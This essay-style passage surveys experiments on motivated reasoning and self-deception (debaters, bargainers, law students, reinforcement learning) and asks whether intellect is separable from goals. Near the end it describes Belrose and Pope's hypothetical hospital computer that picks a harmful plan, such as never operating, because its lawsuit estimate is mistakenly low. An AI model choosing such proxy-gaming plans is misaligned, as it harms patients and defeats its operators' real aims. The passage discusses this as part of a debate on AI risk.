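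Debaters at the online tournaments had evidently listened to their opponents, because they could think of 2.8 arguments for the other side on average before a debate and 3.5 after it. The debate also seems to have reduced their political disagreements over the facts from 4.6 points to 1.4, though neither figure is very precise. Nobody scored points in the debates by defending their own politics, and many debaters had just argued against their own side. The disagreement that came from the draw lasted longer. About 80 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs remained on the second day of the online tournaments, after the debaters had moved on to other motions.

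Mercier and Sperber can accept this result, because they expect argument to work best when people share an interest in the right answer. Debaters want to beat each other, and only the adjudicators have the job of listening fairly. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people negotiated a wage as the union or the management, knowing that a strike would cost both sides money. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured itself, but less so after the negotiation than before it. Unlike the debaters, the negotiators needed an agreement, so they had a reason to take the other side's view seriously.

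More experienced debaters showed less bias in their factual beliefs, but not in their confidence. After preparation, the gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among those with more than the median number of years in debating, compared with about 10 among the others. Practice may have taught the experienced debaters to keep their beliefs apart from their arguments, or people who are good at this may stay in debating longer. Adjudicators at the online tournaments also expected the bias. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to predict the factual gap, their average prediction was 10.5 points, compared with an actual gap of 7.8.

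### When does the bias enter?

People who look for arguments for one side find more of them, which explains part of the shift. While preparing, the debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. If each argument multiplies the odds that a side has the better case by 1.2, one extra argument moves a debater from even odds to 1.2 to one, or a 55 per cent chance that her side has the better case. By the same reasoning, her opponent gives her side 45 per cent. Both have correctly weighed the arguments they know, but they forget that they know these arguments because they went looking for them.

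Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this one-sided search accounts for 44 per cent of the effect on confidence but only 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs. The difference makes sense, because a good argument against free movement is little evidence of how many people in a survey disliked the Schengen Area. Most of the effect on factual beliefs must come from something else, and the experiment does not show what.

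A bargaining experiment gives better evidence about the stage at which a goal affects judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and three colleagues used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two people received the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that they had the same information. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded the motorcyclist, with a small bonus for a good guess, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and every five minutes without agreement cost both of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed to agree, they had to accept the judge's award of $30,560.

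Some pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before they read the testimony. The others found out only after reading it and writing down their estimates. Pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often. In these pairs, the motorcyclist's guess about the award also exceeded the driver's by about $25,500 more than in the other pairs.

The guesses show that a role biases people's estimates, but they reveal little about when the bias enters, because people who had not yet learned their roles had no side to favour. The settlements are better evidence of timing. Every pair had roles during the negotiation, so if a new goal could easily change a judgement already made, the pairs who learned their roles late should have failed to settle as often as the rest. They settled more often, so much of the bias probably enters while people are reading and weighing the evidence.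 Autor similarly describes the hypothesis as the idea that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate. Writing the estimate down may also have helped, since it gave people an unbiased figure to return to.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the replication favoured there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success. They also found that participants' weighing of the legal arguments in their own favour completely explained the effect of knowing one's role on settlement. This too suggests that the bias enters when people judge the evidence.

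A new goal can change beliefs quickly, even in people trained to argue either side. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools, in which students acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. Students in each group of three were randomly assigned to be the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or the judge. Afterwards, more than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, but fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers did, and the judges fell in between. The true probability is unknown, but both groups of lawyers were predicting the same case, so at least one group must have been biased. Most classes had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. One class received its roles five days in advance and showed a smaller gap, though it also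 had a different amount to read.

Spamann calls this "role-induced bias" rather than motivated reasoning, because people remain biased after they give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour their side. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) describe related experiments in which an assigned role shifted people's own verdicts. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests why the effect might last. An auditor who has just argued that a client should keep her firm because it can help the client succeed will easily remember those arguments when she reports on whether the client's business can survive.

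What we call this effect matters little to whether intellect can be separated from goals. A debater may have had no wish, apart from wanting to win, for it to be true that many British people disliked the Schengen Area. But if she had been randomly assigned the other side, she would probably have found the same statement less believable.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

A shift like this might help people persuade others, even though it looks like a defect. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. Lying takes mental effort, and Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* lists signs that can give a liar away, such as longer pauses, a higher voice and fewer gestures. Someone who believes what she says has nothing to hide, and other people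 may punish her less if they discover the truth. By the same reasoning, a person who overrates herself will seem more confident than she should, which often brings social advantages.

On this theory, the woman who wants her neighbours to think there are no mushrooms in the wood should come to believe it herself. But then she would go without mushrooms too. Self-deception benefits her only if she gains more from persuading others than she loses by holding the false belief, or if some part of her mind keeps track of the truth. Von Hippel and Trivers propose a division of this kind between mental processes. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that the theory ignores the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive, and does not address why anyone should find a self-deceiver credible. If people often deceive themselves, a sensible listener should be wary of sincere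 confidence too.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test and compared each person's score with those of three others. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", played by other participants, that they had done well. The rest did not know about this yet. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and could win money for an accurate answer.

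The right answer was 50 per cent on average. People who expected to persuade an employer said 62.0 per cent, and the others said 57.8. The difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant if the experimenters left out one person who had said 5 per cent. However, a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 per cent compared with 54.4. The participants gave their estimates after finishing the test but before speaking to an employer, so merely expecting to persuade someone seems to have made them more confident.

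Confident people may also be more charming, so to find out whether confidence itself persuades, the experimenters had to vary it at random. They did this by giving people unreliable feedback. A computer drew a ball for each person from one of two virtual urns. The urn for people in the top two held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and the urn for everyone else held 5 black and 15 red. A black ball therefore suggested that a person was in the top two, but one draw in four was misleading. Two people who had done equally well could end up with different levels of confidence by luck. Each person then met four employers and told each of them, in a scripted sentence, how likely he or she was to have been in the top two. The employers earned money for judging correctly.

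Overconfident people were more persuasive. Employers rated people who drew a black ball 5.7 points higher than equally successful people who drew a red one. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimated that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's rating by 0.32 points. Much of this effect remained after they controlled for the number the person had stated, as we would expect if sincerity shows in the face or voice.

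The benefit of self-deception was small, though. In the first experiment, expecting to persuade raised confidence by 4.2 points, which should raise an employer's rating by only 4.2 × 0.32 ≈ 1.3 points. The larger difference in the follow-up would raise it by about 2 points. Greater confidence did not seem to sway employers who had been given a short lesson in spotting lies, but very few of the people they met happened to have drawn a misleading ball, so this result is weak evidence.

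In a second test of the theory, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance and looked for feedback in ways likely to bring good news. Their extra confidence made them more persuasive.

The debating tournaments fit the theory less well. Everyone there knows that sides are assigned by lot, so a debater should gain little from seeming sincere, yet the debaters' beliefs shifted anyway. Mercier and Sperber's explanation, that people look for reasons to convince others and end up convincing themselves as a by-product, seems at least as good. Schwardmann and colleagues say their experiment cannot decide between the two explanations. The intelligence test finding is harder to explain as a by-product, because the participants had not yet argued for anything, though they may have started thinking of reasons why they had done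 well.

### Paying people to be right

If a goal of persuading others biases people's beliefs, a goal of being accurate might correct them, but it won't necessarily remove the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that a person can have a strong accuracy goal and a strong directional goal at the same time. For example, a debater offered money for a correct answer still wants to win the debate.

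At the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly set the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50. After preparation, the gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the smaller prize and 8.1 with the larger one, so the larger prize had no visible effect. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the smaller prize and 5.0 with the larger one. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that the larger prize may have reduced the gap.

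The debaters also had less money at stake than a tenfold increase suggests. Adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue, had a 69.3 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 65.3 per cent for debaters with €50 at stake. The 4-point difference was worth only about €2 on average, which someone about to give a speech might well ignore. A debater who cared about the €2 would also have had to notice that her beliefs had shifted. Schwardmann and colleagues mention one earlier experiment in which people distorted their beliefs less when it cost them more, and two in which the cost made no difference.

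Paying rival partisans for correct answers has often brought their answers closer together, but it may have changed only what they reported. Suppose a voter says unemployment rose under a government she dislikes, when it fell, but gives the right answer once she can win money for it. She may have known the truth all along. Or she may never have thought about it properly until the money gave her a reason to, in which case her belief has changed. She might even think the official figures are fake but repeat them because she knows the experimenter will mark her answer against them, which would make her paid answer less sincere than her unpaid one.

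An experimenter could also use the timing from Babcock's experiment, telling some people about the payment before they read the evidence and others only afterwards. If payment worked only when people knew about it beforehand, it would probably be changing how they read. If it worked equally well afterwards, it could be changing only their answers, though it might also make them think again. Asking the same people later without payment would show whether the improvement lasted.

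This problem is less serious for the debaters. Even the smaller prize gave them a reason to report what they really believed, and the gap in factual beliefs remained. The partisans in Stein and colleagues' experiment also stayed biased when paid, but they already held their political opinions, whereas the debaters had received their sides at random 15 minutes earlier.

### Warnings and lists of weaknesses

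Telling people to be neutral does not seem to help. In two semesters of the law school exercise, half the students saw a reminder before making their predictions that they had been acting as advocates and that the instructor now wanted their opinion as neutral observers. Spamann found that the reminder had no detectable effect on the bias.

Babcock and her colleagues had a similar experience when they told bargainers about the bias. The bargainers expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to consider themselves immune, and they settled no more often than before. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried a different approach with 49 pairs of business students and the same motorcycle case. After reading the testimony, the students in about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

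This worked very well. The motorcyclist's guess about the judge's award was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's in ordinary pairs, but only $4,676 higher in pairs who had listed their weaknesses. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. The instructions also told students that people in their position are often surprised by how badly the judge rules against them, so some may have adjusted their guesses for that reason. Still, telling people about the bias had achieved nothing by itself, so the list probably mattered. Lord and colleagues had got a similar result by asking people to consider the opposite.

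The debaters' one-sided search suggests why. Someone who has thought of four arguments for her side and two against will still favour her side after a warning, however fairly she weighs the six. If she lists the weaknesses in her case, she may think of two more arguments against it. This does not explain why the debaters' views still differed after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. It may matter that they had to answer those arguments in front of the adjudicators, while the business students only had to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

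A warning may have more effect when it is about a specific piece of information that people can ignore. In the University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, Diogo Ferrari describes an experiment in which 798 American adults judged eight policies. Some learned which party supported each policy, and some also read a warning that parties sometimes back policies their own voters would reject if they thought about them carefully. Among Republicans, the warning reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement by 13.8 percentage points. Among Democrats, it reduced the effect of a Democratic endorsement by 6 points, but this result was less certain, and the warning did not significantly reduce the effect of every type of endorsement.

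People who read the warning also became less sure that they could tell what a policy was about from which party supported it. This may make them less biased, but it may also make them ignore useful information. The experiment measured support for policies, so it does not show whether a warning changes people's factual beliefs.

### A new goal for the same skill

The debaters were assigned sides at random, often a different side from the round before. They had 15 minutes to prepare a case, which they then argued before expert adjudicators. Those whose opinions at the start of the tournament matched their side scored only slightly higher, and the difference may be due to chance. So they seem to have argued about as well for positions they doubted as for positions they believed. But their assigned side still affected what they thought was true, even when they could win money for being right.

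This failure may be partly avoidable. People in the bargaining experiment who had written down an estimate before they learned their roles found it easier to agree. A lawyer usually cannot do the same, because she knows who her client is before she sees the evidence. But she could show the file to a colleague without saying which side had hired her.

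## What kind of mind would produce these findings?

Debaters can argue for whichever side they are assigned, but being assigned a side changes what they believe. To explain this, we have to change the picture of a goal slot and a separate engine, and we could do so in at least three ways. People may value some beliefs for their own sake, as they value money or company. The rewards and punishments that train people's actions may also train what they notice and believe. Or the bias may belong to one specialised ability for handling arguments, while people plan and infer using other abilities that lack it.

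### Beliefs as goods

In *Mindful Economics* (2016), the economists Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. In standard economic theory, information cannot harm a person, since she can always ignore it. Yet many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, refuse a free and accurate test for it. Bénabou and Tirole explain this by supposing that people benefit from the beliefs themselves. Some beliefs feel good, such as the expectation of a long life. Others are useful. A student who is confident of passing finds it easier to keep studying, and a salesman who believes in his product is more convincing.

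A toy model, far simpler than the one they use, shows how such a person would choose a belief. Let p be the probability that an unbiased reading of the evidence gives to some pleasant claim, and b the probability she settles on. Believing the claim is worth w to her, and k measures how much errors cost her. She chooses b to maximise:

wb − (k/2)(b − p)²

The penalty grows with the square of the error, so small exaggerations are cheap and large ones expensive. At the best value of b, going slightly higher would add exactly as much cost as pleasure. That means w = k(b − p), and therefore:

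b = p + w/k

If p is 0.4, w is 0.1 and k is 0.5, she settles on 0.6. If errors harm her ten times as much, k is 5 and she settles on 0.42.

This mind's intellect is still almost entirely neutral between goals. It does whatever best serves the goals it has, and it could pursue different ones tomorrow. Its intellect and goals fail to separate only because one of those goals is to hold a particular belief.

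But she seems to need to know p to depart from it. Bénabou and Tirole's fuller model avoids this difficulty by spreading the process over time. A person gets bad news and then misreads it, explains it away or forgets it. Later she acts on what she remembers, without knowing what she has lost. This can work even on someone who knows she forgets bad news. Suppose a firm writes to the half of its employees whose work is poor, and half of those who get a letter have forgotten it a year later. An employee who remembers no letter can reason that 50 per cent of the staff never got one and 25 per cent have forgotten theirs, so the chance that her work is good is 50/75, or two in three. Three-quarters of the staff will reach this conclusion about themselves, though only half do good work, and none of them has made a mistake in probability.

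If people treat beliefs as goods, their beliefs should shift towards what benefits them. In one experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people predicted a series of events and then received random stakes in the outcomes. People who would now do badly if their prediction came true tended to reverse it, even though the experimenters paid for accuracy. Prior beliefs cannot explain the reversals, because the experiment compared people's new predictions with their own earlier ones. Caution cannot explain them either, because a cautious person would have kept the original prediction so that the accuracy payment would offset some of the loss. In another experiment, Guy Mayraz randomly made people "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. Each group's forecasts were biased towards the price that would benefit it, and the bias was larger when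 more money depended on the price.

The model also allows w to be negative. An athlete who needs to keep training may benefit from crediting her past wins to luck, and with w at −0.1 she would rate her chances at 0.2 instead of 0.6. Bénabou and Tirole use this flexibility to tell motivated beliefs from ordinary mistakes, since a fixed tendency to optimism would never make anyone underrate herself. Anger is another sign, because someone who merely reasons badly has no cause to resent new evidence, yet people often resent evidence about their religion or politics. Bénabou and Tirole's third sign, that able people are often the most biased, rests partly on Kahan's early results, which most of the later and larger experiments did not support.

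### When errors cost more

The debating tournaments can test the toy model, because the prize for an accurate answer was ten times larger on some questions than on others. If losing the prize were the only penalty for error, the gap between the two sides should have been a tenth as large on the questions with the larger prize. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the gap in factual beliefs did not shrink, and their margin of error rules out a fall as large as the predicted one. The gap in confidence fell by less than half, but its margin of error includes both the predicted fall and no fall.

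The model could still be right if the prize was only a small part of a debater's incentive to be accurate. Under the tournament's scoring rule, the expected loss is the prize multiplied by the square of the distortion. A debater who shifts her answer by 4 points loses 5 × 0.04² euros, or less than a cent, with the small prize and 8 cents with the large one, and only if the researchers draw that question for payment. Suppose her other reasons for wanting to know the facts, such as not looking ignorant in her speech, already contribute 0.5 to k, while the small prize adds 0.01 and the large one 0.1. With w at 0.1, the larger prize then reduces her distortion only from 0.196 to 0.167, a 15% change that the experiment could not have detected.

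Another defence is that debaters saw the size of the prize next to the questions, after they had prepared their case. On Bénabou and Tirole's account, people distort news as it comes in, so debaters would have needed to know how much they stood to lose from an error while they were still preparing.

Both defences are reasonable, but they leave the model with little support from the debaters. Mayraz's experiment is also a problem for the model. Schwardmann and colleagues list it among those in which the cost of a mistaken belief made no difference, although the forecasts did change with the money that depended on the price. In the toy model the distortion is w/k, so doubling w should have as much effect as halving k. If people respond to what they would like but hardly at all to the cost of an error, they are probably not weighing one against the other. The wish may be affecting their beliefs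 more automatically.

### Reward in the wrong place

The blogger Scott Alexander describes one such way in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and actions that turn out worse become less likely. Someone who goes to a country full of lions and gets mauled should become less inclined to make such plans. But the same rule would be disastrous in the part of the brain that recognises lions. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from reward would learn not to see lions, and the person would soon be eaten. Alexander concludes that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions but not the parts that work out what is there.

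Some actions are also ways of finding something out. Most people who glimpse a yellowish blob out of the corner of their eye would turn their head to see what it is, even though they may not like what they find. Yet many who suspect that they are behind on their taxes cannot bring themselves to open the file. Alexander suggests that the brain may handle new kinds of task, such as taxes and politics, partly with machinery that reward can train. It cannot rely on that machinery entirely, or people could teach themselves that their taxes were paid, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. But relying on it even slightly would be enough to teach them not to look. Alexander offers this as speculation, without experiments to support it.

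In a mind like this, reasoning stays neutral wherever reward cannot shape it. Its beliefs should go wrong mainly where they depend on what the person chooses to check, as they did for the people who repeated a medical test only after bad news. The account also explains why a larger prize made so little difference, since a habit that took years to form need not change when the prize does. It has more trouble explaining how quickly the debaters changed. They had never been rewarded for thinking that many British people disliked the Schengen Area, so reward could only have trained some more general habit, such as dwelling on whatever helps one's side. The patient who is convinced that he is ill is even harder to explain, because every twinge he notices makes him miserable, which should teach him to stop noticing.

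### Learning about meaningless symbols

If the bias begins in the way people learn from reward, it should appear even when they have no pride or politics to protect. Lebreton and Palminteri (2023), in *Motivated beliefs may root in biased (reinforcement) learning*, argue that it does. They describe a task in which people choose again and again between two abstract symbols, each of which pays out with a probability they have to discover. The usual model of such learning gives each symbol a value V and corrects it after every outcome:

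new V = V + α × (outcome − V)

The learning rate α determines how much a surprise changes the value. An unbiased learner has the same α for good and bad surprises, but a model with a higher α for good ones fit most participants' choices best.

Uneven learning rates produce lasting optimism. Suppose a symbol pays £1 half the time and nothing otherwise, and a learner's α is 0.3 after a win and 0.1 after a loss. Her estimate V stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall. Then 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V, so V is 0.75. She goes on expecting about 75p from a symbol worth 50p on average, however often she tries it.

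Lebreton and Palminteri report the same asymmetry in tasks where people had to avoid losses or electric shocks, and in monkeys and rodents. In their 2022 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, they therefore reject the idea that these biases are specific to elaborate beliefs about oneself and the world. In later work, people whose learning was more asymmetric were also more overconfident about their choices. Lebreton and Palminteri suggest that motivated beliefs could come from an asymmetry built into the brain, and think this challenges the leading economic theories.

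The learning seems to favour outcomes that suggest a person chose correctly, rather than all pleasant outcomes. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) gave one group of 20 people the usual task. Another 20 did the task but also saw what the symbol they had rejected would have paid. If good news always counted for more, the second group should have learned more from the rejected symbol's wins. Instead, they learned more from its losses, which were signs that they had chosen correctly.

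Free choice seems to matter too. Research quoted in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* found the bias in free choices but not in those the experimenter had fixed. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* similarly reports that when people could decide what to look at, they favoured the option they had already picked, which made them less likely to change their minds. When the experimenters showed them that option for longer, it had no such effect.

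So even if the symbols are meaningless, choosing one gives a person something to be right about. Bénabou and Tirole can make sense of this, because they think people value evidence that they judged a situation correctly from the outset. The results give less support to Alexander's proposal, in which people learn to look away from bad news, because participants in the symbol task see every outcome and give some of them too little weight.

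A more mundane possibility is that people repeat their earlier choices out of habit, whatever the outcome. In a statistical model that omits this habit, the repetition will look like a failure to learn from losses. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed the 2017 data and found that, among people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices, the bias disappeared once the model included a habit that builds up gradually.

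Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) showed in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that an analysis can produce a false finding of bias even when its model includes people's habit of repeating choices. They used the designs of ten published experiments to simulate people who repeat choices but learn evenly, and the standard analysis showed biased learning in nearly all of the designs. They estimated that one common design would need about 7,000 choices per person to eliminate the false result, while the experiments usually have 200 to 400.

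They then compared the bias in each real experiment with that in its simulated counterpart. Five of the ten real experiments showed significantly more. When they measured the bias relative to how fast people learned overall, only four did, compared with eight in the older analysis. Together, the ten experiments still showed a real bias. People probably do learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices, but the results of several experiments that seemed to show this could also be explained by habit.

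Such a bias may even be useful. *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning* (2022) reports simulations in which biased learners earned more than unbiased ones, especially when their decisions were noisy. Suppose one symbol is worth 60p and another 40p. A momentary error of 30p in favour of the worse symbol would make an unbiased learner choose it. If bias had pushed her estimates apart to 80p and 20p, the same error would not change her choice. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* adds that a sensible learner should use what she already believes to interpret an ambiguous outcome, so some of the apparent bias may be good reasoning. This kind of bias favours whatever the person has just chosen, so if a different goal had led her to choose differently, it would favour that choice instead.

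### A specialist among other abilities

Mercier and Sperber treat more of the intellect as neutral between goals, because they confine the bias to the search for arguments. On their account, a hunter might judge the distance to a deer without bias and then argue one-sidedly about where to look for the next one.

If they are right, people's beliefs should shift when they look for reasons, and distraction should reduce the bias by hindering the search. Ditto's group found that distracted people were much less critical of bad news, which is hard to explain if wishes act on beliefs automatically. The results from the debaters fit less well. If producing arguments is the only source of bias, the debaters' one-sided search for arguments should explain nearly all of the shift in their beliefs, but it explained only part. However, counting arguments is a crude measure, since a debater may think of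 only two and find them overwhelming.

Schwardmann and colleagues add that debaters may fail to correct for their one-sided search because they do not realise they need to, or because they do not want to. If they do not want to, part of the bias comes from valuing the belief, as Bénabou and Tirole would expect.

The animal experiments are a more serious difficulty. Rats do not argue, and ENS's *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms* (2022) suggests that the learning biases may have arisen in an ancestor that lived long before our species. A person who favours a symbol because she picked it, without looking for reasons to favour it, seems to show a bias that arises outside reasoning. Mercier and Sperber accept that this kind of bias would count against their theory.

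They could answer that these are different biases. Learning slightly too little from a loss is very unlike composing four objections to a study of the death penalty. The two could easily work together, though. An old tendency to favour one's own choices would determine which side a person takes, and a newer skill would let her produce arguments for it.

### Does bias rule out a goal slot?

These findings are compatible with people having a goal slot, as the toy model shows. A mind could have a working slot that held two goals, winning the debate and thinking well of its own side. It would then distort its beliefs because doing so served one of those goals.

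Better arguments against goal slots do not depend on bias. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject what they call goal realism, the view that a system's goal is a real component that comes before its behaviour and explains it. They prefer goal reductionism, which holds that talk about goals summarises patterns in behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many habits that different situations set off, and people may find it convenient to say the AI wants something.

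Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital computer. One program suggests plans for an operation, another estimates how likely each plan is to end in a lawsuit, and the computer picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The computer has an explicit internal objective, but what it does depends just as much on which plans the first program suggests. They think that if it were given a vast number of suggestions, it would pick one that got a mistakenly low estimate, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than devise a cunning way to prevent lawsuits.

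Kunda's account of motivated reasoning is similar, because what people conclude depends on what they can remember as well as on what they want to believe. If they can't recall a decent justification for the belief they want, they may end up believing something they hate. Knowing only their wishes is therefore not enough to predict their conclusions.

Belrose and Pope also argue that goal slots are inefficient, and quote the writer Beren Millidge on the reasons. An engine ready for any goal would have to store all the information that any possible goal might require, and could not use shortcuts that work for only one. Specialising is more efficient, and people plainly do it. A taxi driver who knows the fastest route to every hotel may have no idea which streets are pleasant to walk down. He is better equipped for some goals than others even though he doesn't want the facts to be one way or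 another, so bias is not the only evidence against a neutral intellect.

One reply is that goal reductionism may be roughly right about language models but is wrong about people. Belrose and Pope's evidence is that engineers usually get better results by training a whole neural network for one task than by assembling it from reusable parts. But evolution produced animals with separate hearts and kidneys without assembling them from parts. People also solve unfamiliar problems by breaking them into smaller ones. A couple planning a wedding have to find a hall, then a caterer, then a bus for the guests, and they apply much the same thinking to each. This requires some way of holding a temporary goal in mind and reasoning towards it. A reductionist could call that another summary of behaviour, but it could equally be a mechanism in the brain that researchers have yet to describe.

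People may therefore have something like a slot for temporary goals but not for final goals. Carlsmith doubted that any small adjustment could turn a family man into a devotee of the distant future, and none of the experiments on assigned goals tested this. The debaters wanted to win both before and after the draw, which changed only what they had to argue to win.

### A search that takes any conclusion

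Motivated reasoning seems to require a mind that can hold temporary goals. A person starts from a conclusion and searches for reasons to support it, and the same search would give her reasons for the opposite conclusion if she started there. Debaters can do this for a side they have just been assigned, and the people who answered as the green cab company's lawyer may have done it too.

An intellect tied to one goal would look different. It might, for example, find endless reasons to think its owner important but none to support private military companies. People's ingenuity in defending whatever they happen to favour can be evidence against separation, but the more ingenious they are, the better the evidence that they can redirect at least one powerful kind of search.

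It matters who picks the conclusion, though. A lawyer knows that hers comes from her client. The heavy coffee drinkers who found fault with a study of caffeine probably hadn't decided to look for faults. If people's wishes usually determine their conclusions before they notice, they can search for reasons to support any conclusion but have little control over which one. People who considered the opposite result did show some control, but they had to be prompted.

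Finding reasons for a belief is also a different task from finding means to a goal. An engineer who wants to believe her bridge is safe looks for whatever would satisfy an inspector, but if she wants the bridge to be safe, she looks for whatever might make it collapse. She can do either, but people who are good at finding reasons may be poor at finding means, and most experiments on motivated reasoning test only how people find reasons.

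Redirecting the search also leaves its earlier results in place. Suppose a saleswoman has spent five years telling customers that a rival car maker's cars break down, and has come to believe it. If she moves to the rival, she can immediately sell its cars with all her old skill. But if her new employer asks her how much to set aside for repairs, she will name too high a figure, however much she now wants the company to do well.
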